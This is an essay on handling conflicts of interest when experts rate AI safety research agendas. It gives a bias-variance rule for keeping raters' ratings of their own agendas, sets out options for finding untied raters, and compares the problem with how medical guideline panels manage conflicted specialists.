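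A strict rule could also exclude raters over links that hardly matter. According to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages research expenses for 26 groups and helps Coefficient Giving administer grants. Few researchers would inflate a rating because they share an administrator with the group they are rating.

The next large source of money may tie researchers to the AI companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Only part of that would go to AI safety. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation as the likely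 main channels. A researcher who has never worked for an AI company could then rely on a donor whose wealth depends on the value of one. TNW argues that outside scrutiny of the companies will depend on their valuations. Excluding everyone with such a donor from a survey might leave hardly anyone to rate Anthropic or OpenAI.

Funders can weaken some of these ties. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that, by default, it and Good Ventures would donate their shares in the for-profit AI companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that the companies' profits don't influence their AI policy grants. This doesn't affect shares that individual donors own.

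The most practical rule is to exclude ratings of an item by its employees, founders and board members, and by people whose salary comes from a grant for it. The organizer can keep ratings from people who only share a funder with the item and report their average separately. Excluding these ratings would harm the results far more than their bias is likely to.

### When keeping own ratings gives the smaller error

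Leaving out own ratings removes the bias they add, but it also leaves fewer ratings to average, which increases random error. Expected squared error measures both effects. It is the average squared difference between an item's score and its true quality over many hypothetical repeats of the survey, and it equals the score's squared bias plus its variance.

Let *n* people rate an item, of whom *m* have ties to it. Every rating contains random noise with standard deviation *σ*, and own ratings are also too high by *b*. If the organizer keeps all the ratings, the average is too high by *mb*/*n*, and its expected squared error is

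(*mb*/*n*)² + *σ*²/*n*.

If the organizer leaves out own ratings, there is no bias, but only *n* − *m* ratings remain. The expected squared error is then

*σ*²/(*n* − *m*).

Keeping own ratings is better when the first error is smaller than the second. Subtracting *σ*²/*n* from both sides gives

*m*²*b*²/*n*² < *σ*²*m*/(*n*(*n* − *m*)),

and multiplying by *n*²/*m*² gives

*b*² < *σ*²*n*/(*m*(*n* − *m*)).

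With *σ* = 1 and three tied raters out of four, own ratings are worth keeping if the bias is below about 1.15 points, because without them the score would be one person's opinion. With five tied raters out of 20, the limit falls to 0.52 points, because the other 15 can produce a fairly steady average.

The table applies the formula to a 1-to-10 scale and assumes noise of two points. It uses the earlier starting guesses for the bias, which are 0.5 points for people who merely work in an area and 1.5 points for employees, founders and grant recipients.

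| Raters | Raters with ties | Limit on the bias | Keep own ratings if the bias is 0.5? | Keep own ratings if the bias is 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2.31 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | 1.63 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 5 | 1.26 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 5 | 1.03 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 50 | 0.40 | No | No |

When half of the raters have ties, the limit simplifies to 2*σ*/√*n*, so it halves each time the number of raters quadruples. Excluding own ratings is therefore reasonable in a large field, but usually not in a survey with six raters per item.

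The formula assumes that untied raters have no bias, that all raters are equally noisy, and that their errors are independent. If tied raters know the item better, their ratings will be less noisy and more valuable. In the example with five tied raters out of 20, halving the tied raters' noise raises the limit from 0.52 to 0.65.

Shared errors matter more. If the five work together and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 20 ratings has a variance of 0.075, compared with 0.067 for the 15 outsiders alone. The organizer would then do better to leave out the five colleagues than to count each one fully, even if they had no bias. In the group of four, the same correlation only lowers the limit from 1.15 to 1, so own ratings remain useful where there are the fewest raters.

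Noise also varies greatly between items. O'Brien and colleagues report that seven experts nearly agreed on the importance of multi-agent security, with a variance of 0.29 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven experts disagreed sharply about feature and circuit analysis, a branch of interpretability, with a variance of 2.95. If three of the seven had ties in each case, the limits would be 0.41 and 1.31 points. The guess of 1.5 points for employees becomes about 0.67 on this shorter scale, so it would be worth leaving out the ratings of experts with ties for multi-agent security but keeping them for circuit analysis. The limit of 1.31 is probably somewhat too high, because the raters' ties may have caused part of the disagreement.

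Bias affects a ranking only if it differs between items. If two items have the same *n* and *m*, the limit on the difference between their biases is √2 times the limit on *b*, because both items contribute noise. That is 1.63 points for the group of four and 0.73 for the group of 20.

The proportion of an agenda's raters who have ties to it matters too. If everyone overrates their own agenda by one point, an agenda with three tied raters out of four gains half a point on an agenda with one out of four.

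The organizer can also reduce the weight of own ratings instead of dropping them. With *σ* = 1 and a bias of one point, the group of four has an expected squared error of 0.81 if everyone counts equally and 1.00 if only the outsider counts. Giving the three insiders 43% of the total weight, instead of 75%, lowers the error to 0.57. Finding the best weight requires an estimate of the bias, but even a rough estimate usually gives a smaller error here than counting own ratings fully or not at all.

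### Untied raters from outside the agenda

Universities are the largest source of extra raters. Of 954 AI safety papers in 2026 conference proceedings, only 150 had an identifiable safety organization, program or funder behind them. Some shortages of raters in past surveys probably arose because of who responded, rather than because there were too few experts. Of the 29 areas that O'Brien and colleagues dropped, 20 concerned fairness, accountability, ethics or privacy, which have large academic communities. The team had invited people roughly evenly across categories, but the responses were uneven.

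If researchers don't rate their own agendas, academics can't replace them as raters in every case. Of 2,328 safety papers in conference proceedings across several years, only nine were about control and five were about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. A typical machine learning professor may know neither agenda well enough to rate it.

Outsiders may still be able to answer part of the question. Several respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues thought that AI evaluations could borrow methods from experimental psychology, such as checks that a test measures what it should. A psychologist could judge whether an evaluations project does this well without a view on AI catastrophe. The organizer could ask such people whether the work is sound and leave its importance to raters who know the field. Academics also favor their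 own methods, so it would be better to choose these outsiders from several disciplines.

Former staff know an agenda from the inside, but there are few of them. If an organization of 30 loses 15% of its staff each year, about nine people will have left in the past two years. At a 10% response rate, about one would answer. Personal invitations might raise that to five or six, though some may still have a stake or a grudge. What earlier leavers know goes out of date quickly because the field's methods change every year.

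Paying reviewers would let a survey ask for more than first impressions. If each reviewer spends two days reading about an agenda at $100 an hour, three reviewers for each of 30 agendas would cost $144,000. That is less than 0.01% of the funding that Manifund expects for 2026. Two days of reading won't replace years of experience, but it should be enough to find the main results, the best criticism and any failed replications.

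A reviewer who is paid by Coefficient Giving and hopes for more work from it may hesitate to criticize an agenda it supports. The organizer can reduce this problem by paying a fixed fee in advance and letting the outside statistician choose the reviewers. A funder with more varied backers may also help. The Astralis Foundation, for example, says that no single donor dominates its funding and that it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. But it also makes AI safety grants, so it shouldn't pay for reviews of its grantees.

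Paying evaluators doesn't guarantee their independence either. Lightcone Commons, a new process for distributing grants, charges donors a 2% fee for its evaluators. On the $45 million it expects to distribute in its first round, the fee would come to $900,000, or $60,000 each if its 15 confirmed evaluators shared it equally. The evaluators include Nate Soares of MIRI and Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone itself. Good pay attracts well-informed people, but in AI safety those people usually have ties to organizations in the field.

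Researchers from competing agendas are the easiest substitutes to find because they are already taking the survey, but they may be biased against the agenda they are rating. If three insiders rate an agenda one point too high and three competitors rate it half a point too low, the average of all six is a quarter of a point too high. Leaving out the insiders makes the average half a point too low, which is twice the error. The break-even formula does not account for this because it assumes that untied raters are unbiased.

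Figure-skating judges penalized close rivals far less than they favored compatriots. If AI safety researchers behave the same way, competitors' ratings are, on average, a good substitute for researchers' ratings of their own agendas. The danger of bias against rivals is greatest when two small agendas depend on the same grant program and each supplies most of the other's raters. The organizer should make sure that some of each agenda's raters come from agendas that don't compete with it.

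### How medical guideline panels manage

Medicine has faced the same shortage for decades. The doctors who know a treatment best often take research money or consulting fees from its manufacturer, or earn much of their income by providing it. Panels that write treatment guidelines therefore can't always find specialists without conflicts of interest.

In 2011, the US Institute of Medicine published standards under which panels should choose members without conflicts of interest where possible. The Institute recognized that some panels can't do their work without conflicted specialists, but said that those specialists should be a minority and that nobody with a conflict should chair the panel.

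The American College of Chest Physicians went further in its 2012 guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots. It put a research-methods specialist without important conflicts in charge of each chapter, and it treated intellectual conflicts, such as having published research central to a recommendation, as seriously as financial ones. Its policy let experts share their knowledge of the evidence but kept them out of the final decision on any recommendation where they had a conflict. The US Preventive Services Task Force relies mainly on experts in primary care and prevention, and consults disease specialists without giving them a vote.

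A survey could easily require that insiders make up less than half of an agenda's raters. Own ratings would then add an error of less than half their bias to a plain average. But an agenda with three insiders and one outsider would need at least three more outsiders before the organizer could publish a score that included all the insiders. For many small agendas, those outsiders would have to be paid reviewers or people from neighboring fields.

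Guideline panels can rely on generalists more easily than AI safety can, because clinical trials follow standard methods. A generalist with the right training can judge a trial of a drug they have never prescribed. In AI safety, a generalist can check whether an independent team has reproduced an interpretability result, but has much less basis for judging how useful that result will be.

The panel model is still worth copying for agendas with too few untied raters. Four or five untied readers could study the insiders' factual note, question the insiders and then rate the agenda separately. If the organizer can't find enough readers, the insiders' average is worth publishing, provided the report labels it as the insiders' rating of their own agenda and keeps it out of the main ranking.
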